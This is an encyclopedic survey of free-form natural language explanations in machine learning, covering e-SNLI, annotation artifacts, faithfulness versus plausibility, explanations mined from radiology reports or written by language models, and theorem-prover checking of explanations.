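# Free-form natural language explanations for training machine learning models and for judging their decisions

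## What free-form explanations are and why they were preferred to formal language

A free-form explanation justifies, in ordinary sentences, an answer that a machine learning model has given or should give. For example, if a model labels an email as fraudulent, a free-form explanation might be that the sender's address does not match the bank's. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), who survey 65 datasets of explanations in *Teach Me to Explain*, emphasize that the writer may use words and facts that appear nowhere in the input. Papers also call these explanations "natural language explanations" or "rationales". The usual alternatives are highlights, which are words picked out of the input, and formal proofs, which are symbolic derivations in which a program can check every step.

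People write such explanations mainly to train models or to give researchers something to compare with a model's own explanations. Models write them too, and a model's explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. Recent language models also generate a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer, whether or not it is meant for a reader. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that this text, better known as chain of thought, was introduced mainly to improve accuracy. Because the trace comes before the answer, it could have influenced the answer, which an explanation written afterward could not have done.

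Much of the research goes back to a dataset called e-SNLI. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) built it by adding explanations written by crowd workers to about 570,000 items from an existing test of language understanding. They argued that prose was better than formal language for such explanations. Abzianidze (2023), in *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations*, prefers formal language but still credits e-SNLI as the first significant step towards explainable inference.

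### The inference task

The test is natural language inference (NLI). A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open, in which case the label is "neutral". For example, the premise that two doctors are performing surgery on a patient leaves open the hypothesis that they are operating on a man.

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which e-SNLI extends. Paid online workers saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. The original caption became the premise, and each new caption became a hypothesis with its label. For a caption about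 two dogs running through a field, the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a true caption and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers also chose a label, and the majority choice among the five was used. SNLI labels therefore record what people would infer from a caption, which is a looser standard than logical entailment.

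One item in e-SNLI pairs the premise "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" with the hypothesis "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The label is contradiction, and the worker who explained it wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." The grammar is rough, but the explanation is easy to follow.

### The same reason in three forms

As a highlight, this justification would be a few words, perhaps "holds", "stick" and "empty-handed". A reader sees at once where the conflict lies and can ignore the black clothes and the walking away. The highlight leaves out how the words are connected, which the reader can easily supply here, but Camburu and colleagues give an example where relying on the reader is riskier. If the highlighted words are "person", "woman", "mountain" and "outdoors", they do not show whether the model has learned that a woman is a person or,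 wrongly, that a person is a woman. They do not even show that "woman" belongs with "person" and "mountain" with "outdoors". Abzianidze, who argues for formal proofs, likewise objects that highlighted words are part of an explanation but leave out the semantic relations between them.

Highlights have practical advantages. Sun notes that researchers can usually extract them from a trained model without retraining it. They can also delete the highlighted words from the input and see whether the answer changes, which they can't do with a free-form explanation that was never in the input.

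The full sentence states the missing connection. "Implies" gives the connection a direction, and "using hands" adds a fact that neither caption mentions. Wiegreffe and Marasović reproduce another e-SNLI item, in which a race dog runs on a track in the premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." No selection of words from the two captions could express that. The word "usually" also limits the claim to most yards.

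The sentence is imprecise. People can use their hands and still be empty-handed, for example when they wave goodbye. The worker meant that the hand has something in it, and readers make the correction without noticing. A prose explanation can also leave unclear which answer it supports. Camburu and colleagues observe that "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". The explanation gives one step of an argument, and the reader works out the rest from the two sentences being compared.

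A logical version has to be explicit about all of this. One rule that would serve for the stick is:

∀x ∀y (stick(y) ∧ holds(x, y) → ¬empty_handed(x))

In words, for any x and any y, if y is a stick and x holds y, then x is not empty-handed. The direction of the inference is clear, and a program can apply the rule mechanically, but the rule alone does not produce a contradiction. The premise naturally translates as "some adult holds some stick" and the hypothesis as "some adult is walking away empty-handed." Both can be true of a scene with two adults. To derive a contradiction, somebody must add that the captions describe the same adult, a, at the same moment. The premise and the rule then give ¬empty_handed(a), the hypothesis gives empty_handed(a), and the program reports a conflict.

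Bowman and colleagues had met this difficulty in designing the corpus. They gave the example of two sentences, one about a boat sinking in the Pacific and the other about a boat sinking in the Atlantic. The sentences conflict if they describe the same boat but are compatible if they describe two. Tying each pair of captions to a single photograph made it natural to assume one boat. People make this assumption without needing to spell it out, but a formal proof needs it as a premise.

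The rule also omits the reason included in the worker's sentence. It contains only the claim that people holding sticks are not empty-handed. To include the reason, the rule's author would have to add one rule stating that holding a thing means having it in a hand, and another stating that a hand with a thing in it is not empty. The first is false of a dog holding a stick, so it would have to be restricted to people, and perhaps restricted again to exclude sticks held under the arm. Formal logic exposes every gap that a free-form explanation can leave implicit, but the author then has to fill those gaps.

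### The 2018 case for prose

Camburu and colleagues chose free-form language over formal language for three reasons. End users who have to judge a model's reliability can easily understand free-form explanations. People can write them without learning a formal notation, which makes datasets easier to collect. And researchers might eventually be able to mine explanations from the large amount of existing text.

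The argument that free-form explanations are easier to write has held up best. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) translated prose explanations into first-order logic. They found the work slow and dependent on trained experts, and limited themselves to 100 examples from each of three datasets. Crowd workers, by contrast, had written prose explanations for all of SNLI, though the ease of writing them is not evidence of their quality.

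The idea that explanations could be mined from existing text was a conjecture in 2018, and it has proved only partly right. The survey by Wiegreffe and Marasović lists a few datasets that researchers assembled automatically, including LIAR-PLUS, which uses the concluding paragraphs of published fact-checks as explanations for 12,836 claims. Still, over 90% of the collections in the survey relied on human annotators. The conjecture looks better if one counts the general training of language models on web text, which contains many explanations, although nobody has marked which sentences are explanations or whether they are right.

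It is hard to dispute that free-form explanations are readable, but a user can understand an explanation without understanding the model. All three reasons for preferring prose concern the convenience of the people who write or read explanations, not whether prose describes a model's decision more accurately than logic would.

### Better learning and the worry about shortcuts

Researchers hoped that such explanations would help models learn better and make their decisions more transparent. The hope for learning came from an analogy with people, who learn from explanations as well as labelled examples. A sentence of explanation also contains much more information than a three-way label, which has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits and which a model can often guess for the wrong reasons.

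The project was motivated by the worry that models can make correct predictions for the wrong reasons. Camburu and colleagues open with a classifier that distinguished documents about Christianity from documents about atheism with 94% accuracy, partly by relying on header words such as "Posting" and "Host". *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Camburu, 2020), the thesis that grew out of this work, adds a medical example. In the data for a model predicting deaths from pneumonia, patients with asthma died less often than others because their higher risk had led doctors to treat them sooner and more attentively. Doctors who relied on a model that had learned this pattern would send home patients who needed treatment.

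SNLI had the same weakness. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the correct label for 67% of the test items, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses had predictable habits. When asked for a false caption, many wrote "nobody" or described someone sleeping, since sleep rules out almost any other activity. When asked for a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" and "beach" with "outdoors", much as the example in the instructions had done. Gururangan and colleagues then retested three of the stronger NLI models on the items their classifier had got wrong. The best model's accuracy fell from 86.5% on the full test set to 72.7% on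 these items.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same type of clue in data made by having language models follow Bowman's caption instructions, so the problem was not limited to hurried crowd workers.

A correct explanation should be harder to produce through shortcuts than a correct label. For example, "Holds a stick implies using hands" depends on the premise, and a model that has seen only the hypothesis, "walking away, empty-handed", has no information about a stick. Camburu and colleagues tested this with networks that saw only the hypothesis. On the same 100 items, 66 labels were correct but only about 7 explanations were. This is decent evidence that shortcuts are not enough for writing correct explanations. It doesn't show whether a model that has learned to write them stops using shortcuts for its labels, because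 the same network could write explanations properly and still use shortcuts to choose labels.

One of the two main ways to use explanations in training is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further to reproduce given example texts. For the stick item, the input would be the two captions and the target text would be "contradiction" followed by the worker's sentence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and fine-tuning adjusts the model's parameters to make the words of the target more probable. Formally, it minimises −Σ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), where x is the input and w₁, w₂ and so on are the words of the target. Because the model learns to imitate its examples, it also learns their errors.

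Reinforcement learning does not use a target text. The model makes several attempts, a scoring rule gives each a score, and training adjusts the parameters to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends heavily on what the rule measures. If it measures only whether the label is right, an attempt with the right label and a nonsensical explanation gets the same score as one with the right label and a good explanation.

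### Transparency and what makes an explanation good

The second benefit, transparency, depends on what one means by a good explanation. For example, one SNLI pair has a premise about a man inspecting a uniform and the hypothesis "The man is sleeping". A model might correctly answer "contradiction" and add that a man cannot inspect a uniform while asleep.

This explanation can be judged on its plausibility and its validity. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people. Validity is whether the stated reasons, together with the input, logically support the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being valid. Valentino and colleagues classify an argument as "missing plausible premise" if it reads well but follows only with an added, reasonable assumption. They examined only entailments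 among the e-SNLI items, but the stick explanation would probably belong in that class, because it assumes that using one's hands means having something in them.

An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually determined the model's answer. If the model has picked up the clue in SNLI and answers "contradiction" whenever the input contains the word "sleeping", the remark about uniforms is plausible and valid but unfaithful. The model would still answer "contradiction" if the premise were changed to describe a man lying in bed with his eyes shut. Several tests of faithfulness rely on altered inputs like this one, which are called counterfactuals. Camburu distinguishes faithfulness from correctness, by which she means giving the right argument for the right label, and concedes that a correct explanation may still misdescribe how the model decided.

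In the imagined case, a faithful explanation would be "The hypothesis contains the word 'sleeping'." This is a very weak argument, but someone deciding whether to deploy the model would learn far more from it than from the sensible sentence about uniforms. Sun uses the term "utility" for whether an explanation helps a reader achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions or knowing when to rely on the model. Utility varies with the goal, and a valid explanation can lack it. For example, Valentino and colleagues class as valid an e-SNLI explanation that reads "People are bandaging an injured head wound." The premise is about four people bandaging a head wound and the hypothesis is about people bandaging an injured head, so a reader learns nothing new from the explanation.

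An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting. Reading more carefully would not protect the judge, because people cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it. If they already understood the model well enough to tell, they would not need the explanation.

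## Where explanations come from and how often they are wrong

Paid workers wrote most free-form explanations, and the rest come from existing documents, such as medical reports, or from language models. No program can reliably distinguish good explanations from bad ones, partly because people word the same reason in many ways. In e-SNLI's development set, which has three explanations per item, Abzianidze found that the longest explanation for each item averaged about 18 words and the shortest about 9. People therefore estimate error rates by grading a sample, and the rates depend on the graders' criteria.

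### How workers wrote the e-SNLI explanations

Camburu and colleagues recruited 6,325 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker saw a premise, a hypothesis and the correct label, highlighted the words that seemed essential, and then wrote a sentence explaining why the label was correct. For an entailment, workers had to highlight at least one word in the premise, and for a contradiction, at least one in the premise and one in the hypothesis. For a neutral pair, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, a rule meant to keep them from confusing it with the premise.

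Camburu and colleagues required each explanation to include at least half of the highlighted words with the same spelling. Requiring all of them might have pushed workers into bad grammar. The explanation also had to contain words that the worker had not highlighted, since it needed to connect the highlighted ones. The worker's browser rejected explanations shorter than three words and copies of either caption.

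A worker could pass all of these checks with a sentence that explained nothing, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", which fits any neutral pair. Camburu and colleagues compiled a list of such templates and had a program flag every explanation within a few small edits of one. The program flagged 11% of the dataset, and workers wrote new explanations for those items.

Camburu and colleagues graded a random sample of 1,000 explanations by hand. An explanation that made k of the n points it needed scored k/n, and template-like explanations counted as incorrect. The error rate was 9.62% overall, which would mean about 55,000 faulty explanations across the dataset. It was 7.26% for neutral pairs and 9.38% for contradictions, but 19.55% for entailments.

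This is partly because explanations of entailment had to meet a stricter standard. Workers could explain a contradiction by mentioning one conflict between the captions, but to explain an entailment they had to justify every part of the hypothesis that was not already in the premise. For example, one premise describes three young men in hoods standing in a street and facing the camera, and the hypothesis is that three people wearing hoods pose for a picture. Camburu and colleagues counted three necessary points and gave a model's explanation a third of the credit because it established only that the men are people. Workers had an incentive to keep their answers short, and they often stopped after one point.

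Many entailments also leave very little to explain, because the premise almost contains the hypothesis. *On the Diversity and Limits of Human Explanations* (Tan, 2021) reproduces an item with the premise "Men in green hats appear to be attending a gay pride festival" and the hypothesis "Men are attending a festival." The worker wrote, "The men are attending the festival." A real explanation would be that a true description stays true when details are removed, which few people would think to write down. In another example, the premise describes several bikers on a stone road with spectators watching, and the hypothesis is that the bikers are on a stone road. The worker explained that the spectators imply a bike competition, which is doubtful and irrelevant to the hypothesis.

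These error rates would probably be higher under a strict logical standard, such as Valentino and colleagues' test of whether explanations entail the answer.

Explanations are easier to write in prose than in logic, but they still take time. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators each spent about 26 hours labelling and explaining 500 items, or roughly three minutes per item. People also sometimes leave explanations out when they are optional. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), participants added one to 63.5% of their 4,318 responses.

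### Mining explanations from radiology reports

Camburu conjectured that researchers could mine explanations from existing text. *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language* (Kayser, Emde and colleagues, 2022), which Camburu also worked on, gave this idea a serious test, starting from 227,827 chest X-ray reports. Radiologists usually justify their findings in such reports, so the task was to find the sentences that contained explanations and work out what each one explained.

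After talking to clinicians, Kayser and colleagues listed a few phrases, such as "compatible with" and "worrisome for", that reliably mark sentences where a radiologist explains a possible disease by pointing to something visible on the scan. A program called CheXbert then identified which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned and whether the radiologist was certain of them.

It was harder to tell which finding was the evidence and which was the diagnosis. If a sentence mentions both consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and pneumonia, the consolidation is usually the evidence. If it mentions consolidation and atelectasis (a collapse of part of the lung), the consolidation might be evidence for the collapse, or the two might be alternative readings of the same shadow. With a radiologist's help, Kayser and colleagues mapped the clear relationships, wrote 12 rules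 to capture them, and discarded sentences that fitted none. They also removed explanations based on the patient's history or on technical details of the scan. The resulting dataset, MIMIC-NLE, has 38,003 explanations.

One member of the team checked 100 of these explanations and judged 92 correct, meaning that the sentence used the extracted evidence to explain the extracted diagnosis. Most of the mistakes came from CheXbert. This is a good result for the extraction, but weak evidence that the explanations are convincing. When a clinician compared explanations with 50 scans, the radiologists' own sentences scored only 3.2 out of 5 on average. The clinician sometimes disagreed with the radiologist, in some cases because the clinician did not have the patient's history. Other sentences described a change since an earlier scan, which nobody could judge from one image, and a model that learns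 to imitate them will report changes from scans it has never seen.

*WeNLEX* (2026) adds that about 15% of MIMIC-NLE's explanations have no evidence label, either because the radiologist named no evidence or because the evidence was not among CheXbert's 14 findings. It also describes MIMIC-NLE as still the only known dataset of free-form explanations for chest X-ray classification. Mining worked here because radiologists give reasons as part of their job and use standard phrases. Even so, it took expert help and hand-written rules. The 2018 conjecture about large collections of ordinary text was much more ambitious.

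### Language models as authors

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, ran an early comparison of explanations written by people and by a model. They gave GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, between 8 and 24 items with explanations, then a new item with its correct label, and GPT-3 wrote an explanation for the new item. For each item, three crowd workers chose between this explanation and the one in the dataset. Besides e-SNLI, the comparison covered CoS-E and ECQA, two sets of crowd-written explanations for multiple-choice questions about common sense. The examples given to GPT-3 came either from the dataset or from the researchers, who wrote theirs more carefully.

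| Dataset | Source of the examples | Preferred the crowd's | Tie | Preferred GPT-3's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% |
| e-SNLI | researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% |
| ECQA | dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% |
| ECQA | researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% |
| CoS-E | dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% |
| CoS-E | researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% |

GPT-3 did better on all three datasets with the researchers' examples. Its easy win over CoS-E means less because many CoS-E explanations are ungrammatical. The e-SNLI explanations did better against GPT-3's, and in separate ratings they contained more new information and supported the label better. Only 31.5% of GPT-3's explanations for NLI items satisfied all three raters. With five attempts per item, at least one satisfied all three for 51.2% of items.

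Raters' judgments of whether an explanation was acceptable correlated at 0.31 with whether it was grammatical and at only 0.05 with whether it contained new information. Language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so they have an advantage in this kind of test that has little to do with the quality of their reasons.

Later comparisons have the same problem. In *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025), raters gave ChatGPT's explanations of whether rumours were true 4.12 out of 5 for persuasiveness, against 3.67 for human experts' explanations, but scored the two almost equally for soundness, at 3.67 and 3.63. The test covered only ten claims. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) summarizes similar findings that users sometimes preferred a model's answers to programming questions because they were well written, even though they often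 contained errors.

Style can't be the only factor, though. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who also read explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, while those who read experts' explanations got 55.5%. The model's explanations evidently helped people reason, but people still corrected fewer than half of its wrong answers.

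Researchers have also compared human-written and model-written explanations by how useful they are to another model. In *A Rose by Any Other Name*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024) had models predict how 100 people would divide among the three NLI labels. They measured the error as Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)), summed over the labels, where p(y) is the share of people who chose label y and q(y) is the model's prediction of that share, so a perfect prediction has an error of zero. GPT-4o's error was 0.265 without explanations, 0.187 with four people's labels and explanations, and 0.192 with the same labels and model-written explanations, so the model-written explanations were almost as good. Much of the benefit seems to have come from knowing which labels people had chosen, because the error was still 0.252 when GPT-4o had one model-written explanation for each possible label and no human labels.

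*Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which language models read an explanation appended to the hypothesis and then choose the NLI label. An explanation can do well on such a test by revealing the label, even if its reasons are poor. The human explanations in e-SNLI nearly always reveal the label. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to guess the label from the explanation alone, and the network was right 96.83% of the time.

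Researchers collecting human explanations now also have to check that people wrote them. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, a detection program flagged 21 of the 1,542 participants who gave explanations (1.4%) as likely to have used AI-generated text.

### Explaining a label that someone else chose

The explanations in e-SNLI reveal the label because the workers were shown it before they started writing. A worker who would have called a pair neutral still had to defend "contradiction" if that was the label given. In their comparison, Wiegreffe and colleagues also gave GPT-3 the correct label, because raters in pilot tests had tended to rate explanations lower when they disagreed with the label.

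Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, had people choose their own labels and then explain them. They collected at least ten explanations for each of 122 items. For about 13% of the items, people chose the same label for very different reasons. In one item the premise is about being sick of winter, and the hypothesis is "I'm so sick of summer." One person chose contradiction because the premise is about winter, not summer. Another chose it on the reasoning that somebody who hates winter because everything looks dead probably loves summer. Most e-SNLI items have a single explanation, so a dataset like e-SNLI would have recorded only one of these reasons.

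Weber-Genzel and colleagues also let annotators choose their labels. At least a month later, each annotator reread everyone's labels and explanations, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. Annotators upheld 88.57% of their own explanations, and a majority of the other annotators upheld 82.82%. In one case, the premise was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", apparently misreading cents as dollars. All the annotators, including the one who wrote it, later rejected this explanation.

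In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators rejected about 16% of their own explanations for entailment, 18% for contradiction and 6% for neutral. Entailment is therefore not always the hardest label to explain, which fits the idea that e-SNLI's high error rate for entailment came partly from the stricter standard. But the two studies' items are not directly comparable, because Weber-Genzel and colleagues used only items that people had already disagreed about.

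Asking annotators to explain their own labels ensures that each explanation comes from the person who chose the label, but that person may not know why they chose it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) says these explanations capture the annotators' reasoning as they labelled rather than a rationalization afterwards, which is a stronger claim than the procedure can support.

### What people know about their own reasons

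Tan argues that people can label something without being able to explain it. Most drivers can predict that a car will start when they turn the key, but few can say why in any detail. People also leave out steps they consider obvious. Someone explaining why an album released on July 1, 1997 came out in 1997 will not define "year". And people readily explain wrong labels, so an explanation is no evidence that the label is right. Tan concludes that researchers should not assume human explanations are valid enough to train models or to serve as an answer key, although incomplete ones can still be useful.

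Tan also draws on older psychological research, in particular Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

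In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorizing pairs like this one raised the frequency of the intended answers, here "Tide", from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by considering what would plausibly cause them, much as an outsider would. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise.

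Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Stranger than Fiction* also suggests that some shoppers may have taken "why" as a request to justify their choice and never tried to identify its cause. This reading is correct for e-SNLI, because the instructions asked workers for justification.

More recent evidence is more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. The correlation between these ratings and the weights that best fitted each person's choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Other people who saw the same choices were less accurate at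 judging how much each attribute had mattered, so the participants were not just inferring their reasons from their own behaviour.

Labelling captions probably falls between these cases. The reason for a label is often a word in the caption, such as "empty-handed", and people are likely to report it correctly. They are less likely to notice their own habits, such as choosing entailment whenever two captions share most of their words. Even an accurate report would explain only how its writer chose the label, not how a model trained to imitate the report chooses one.

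## Written explanations compared with formal proofs

In the 1980s, several researchers built programs that learned from explanations expressed in logic, which the programs usually constructed themselves. *Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) described a general method that covered many of these programs. It defined an explanation as a proof that an example satisfies the definition of a concept. The program built the proof from a domain theory, a set of rules and facts about the subject.

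### Learning a rule from a single example

In one of their examples, the program has to learn when it is safe to stack one object on another. It starts with the definition that x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. But the program receives only basic facts about objects, such as their volume, density and colour, so it needs a version of the definition in those terms.

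The program gets one example, a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1 on top of a blue end table. According to the domain theory, an object's weight is its volume times its density, an end table weighs 5 by default, and one object is lighter than another if it weighs less. The program can therefore prove that the box weighs 0.1 and the table weighs 5, and that the box is lighter and so safe to stack on the table.

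It then works backwards through the proof, replacing each conclusion with the conditions that the rule behind it required. Specific values become variables wherever the rule would have worked for other values too. The result is:

volume(x, v) ∧ density(x, d) ∧ v·d < 5 ∧ endtable(y) → safe_to_stack(x, y)

In words, the rule is that anything whose volume times density is below 5 is safe to stack on an end table. The rule leaves out the colours because no step of the proof used them. It includes the 5 because the proof relied on the default weight of end tables.

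A program that learned by comparing many labelled examples would have had to test a huge number of simpler features before reaching the product of volume and density. Here the product came from the proof. But the proof used only the part of the original definition about lightness, so the rule is narrower than that definition and doesn't cover heavy boxes on sturdy tables.

In a sense the program learned nothing, since the rule already followed from the domain theory. Mitchell and colleagues accept this, but point out that the best strategy in chess also follows from the rules of the game and is still hard to learn.

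The more serious problem is that the method needs a complete and correct theory. No theory of economics is complete enough to prove that a particular share had to double in price. The rules of chess are complete, but a proof that an opening move is good would take far too long to compute. A theory can also contradict itself. If the program has the volume and density of an end table, it can calculate a weight that differs from the default of 5, leaving two weights for the same table.

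DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, describe a program whose theory is too simple. It has learned that a cup is a stable, open vessel that one can lift, and that a light object with a handle is liftable. The rule about handles came from suitcases. The theory therefore accepts a cup with a suitcase handle across the top, although this looks like a small pail and the hand holding it gets in the way of drinking. Requiring that one can drink from a cup would not solve the problem, because one can lift the pail-cup and drink from it, but not easily at the same time. DeJong and Mooney suggest that when a rule fails like this, the program should go back through its proof to find the step responsible. This is an advantage of proofs, because a network trained on examples does not provide a list of steps to inspect when its prediction is wrong.

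They also wanted programs to construct explanations by watching experts solve problems, so that the experts would never have to describe their methods. They considered that description a bottleneck in building such systems. e-SNLI instead relied entirely on people's ability to put their reasons into words.

### Checking prose with a theorem prover

Nobody has written a domain theory that covers everything in photo captions, but one can treat a free-form explanation as a small piece of one, containing only the facts needed for one item. *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (Quan, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) presents Explanation-Refiner, a system that automatically treats explanations this way.

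In their main example, the premise is "A smiling woman is playing the violin in front of a turquoise background" and the hypothesis is "A woman is playing an instrument." The explanation is "A violin is an instrument." A language model translates the explanation into an axiom, which is a statement that the proof may assume:

∀x (violin(x) → instrument(x))

Leaving out the smile and the background, the premise becomes:

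woman(x) ∧ violin(y) ∧ playing(e) ∧ agent(e, x) ∧ patient(e, y)

Here e is an event of playing, x is the one who plays, and y is what she plays. The hypothesis, which has the same form with "instrument" instead of "violin", is that some such x, y and e exist. The language model then writes a proof that takes the relevant facts from the premise, uses the axiom to get from "violin" to "instrument", and combines the results to derive the hypothesis. Isabelle, a program for checking proofs, checks each step. Here every step passes, so the explanation counts as valid.

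If a step fails, the system gives the language model the error message, the failed step and the sentences involved, and the model rewrites the explanation. In one example, the premise describes a woman in black-framed glasses perusing a photo album, and the hypothesis is "There is a lady with a book." The original explanation was "The lady is looking through a photo album which is a type of book," and Isabelle could not complete the proof. The first rewrite added that a woman can be called a lady, but the proof failed again. The second added that a woman who peruses a photo album has a book with her, and the proof succeeded.

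The final version is logically better, but most people would prefer the original. The added sentence nearly restates the inference the explanation was supposed to support.

Quan and colleagues tested the system on 100 items from each of three datasets. e-SNLI has one sentence of explanation per item. QASC, a set of science questions, typically has two, and WorldTree, which also covers school science, has between one and 16. With GPT-4 as the language model, up to ten rounds of rewriting raised the share of valid explanations from 36% to 84% on e-SNLI, from 12% to 55% on QASC and from 2% to 37% on WorldTree.

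### Why so few explanations passed at first

Quan and colleagues found that low initial rates were often due to syntax errors in the translation, such as a missing bracket or a person in a slot meant for an event. The initial rates therefore do not mean that 64% of e-SNLI explanations are bad. When GPT-4 did the translating and a weaker model, Llama 2, still rewrote the explanations and planned the proofs, Llama 2's success rate on e-SNLI rose from 7% to 65%, so most of its failures had come from translation.

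Other explanations failed because they left out common knowledge. Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, give an example in which a man and a woman sit on a park bench and the hypothesis is "People outside". The explanation is "A man and woman are at the park." The proof fails because the explanation omits that men and women are people and that parks are outdoors, facts a human reader would find it tedious to be told.

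Their 2025 paper introduces a successor called Faithful-Refiner. The language model works out the grammar of each sentence before translating it, which helps it keep track of who did what. The system also tries to prove a falsehood from the axioms. If it succeeds, the axioms contradict each other and could be used to prove anything, so a proof based on them would be worthless. When the system cannot find a proof, the model extracts simple claims from the explanation and a program combines them, which helps the model plan one. For example, from "if it is raining, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, kids cannot play outside", the program derives that kids cannot play outside if it is raining.

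The table below shows the share of valid explanations before and after rewriting.

| Dataset | GPT-4 with Explanation-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 with Explanation-Refiner | DeepSeek-V3 with Faithful-Refiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 36% → 84% | 25% → 69% | 41% → 95% |
| QASC | 12% → 55% | 4% → 38% | 17% → 90% |
| WorldTree | 2% → 37% | 3% → 31% | 7% → 73% |

The last two columns use the same language model, so the improvement comes from the system around it. Much of the improvement depends on telling the model which step of a proof failed. When the 2025 system reported only whether the whole proof had succeeded, DeepSeek-V3's final rate on WorldTree fell from 73% to 41%, and GPT-4o's from 56% to 17%.

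In the 2025 comparison, between 13% and 41% of the same e-SNLI explanations passed at the first attempt, depending on the model and system. The first-attempt pass rate is not yet a good measure of the explanations, because changing the translator can triple it.

### Errors that a prover cannot detect

Isabelle can verify that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not that the axioms are true or mean the same as the original sentences. For example, a proof could still succeed if "some animals are mammals" were mistranslated as "all animals are mammals".

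Quan and colleagues had the language model check for mistakes like this. When they removed the check, DeepSeek-V3's success rate on QASC rose from 90% to 93%. But people who read a sample of the translations found that the share with errors about "all" and "some" had also risen, from 25% to 35%. Judged by its success rate alone, the system would have seemed to work better without the check.

Rewriting an explanation can also introduce false sentences. In the 2024 study, human graders found one false sentence among GPT-4's 55 valid explanations for QASC. A similar mistake was "All tetrapods are defined to have four limbs", which is false because snakes are tetrapods. The graders found no false sentences in the rewritten explanations for the other two datasets, e-SNLI and WorldTree. They also looked for explanations that merely repeated the premise or hypothesis, which a prover readily accepts,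 and found some in WorldTree but none in e-SNLI.

A theorem prover makes one part of grading more reliable, and people still have to do the rest. It is useful for finding gaps in a long scientific explanation, but less useful for explanations like the one about the park, where readers fill the gap without noticing it.

### The case for formal explanations

Abzianidze argues that researchers should give up free-form explanations if they want to grade explanations automatically. Programs that compare wording grade free-form explanations poorly. On e-SNLI, one such program compared each explanation with two written by humans, and it gave mediocre model-written explanations about the same score as a third human explanation. Researchers therefore tend to grade 50 to 100 explanations by hand, which is slow and hard for others to replicate.

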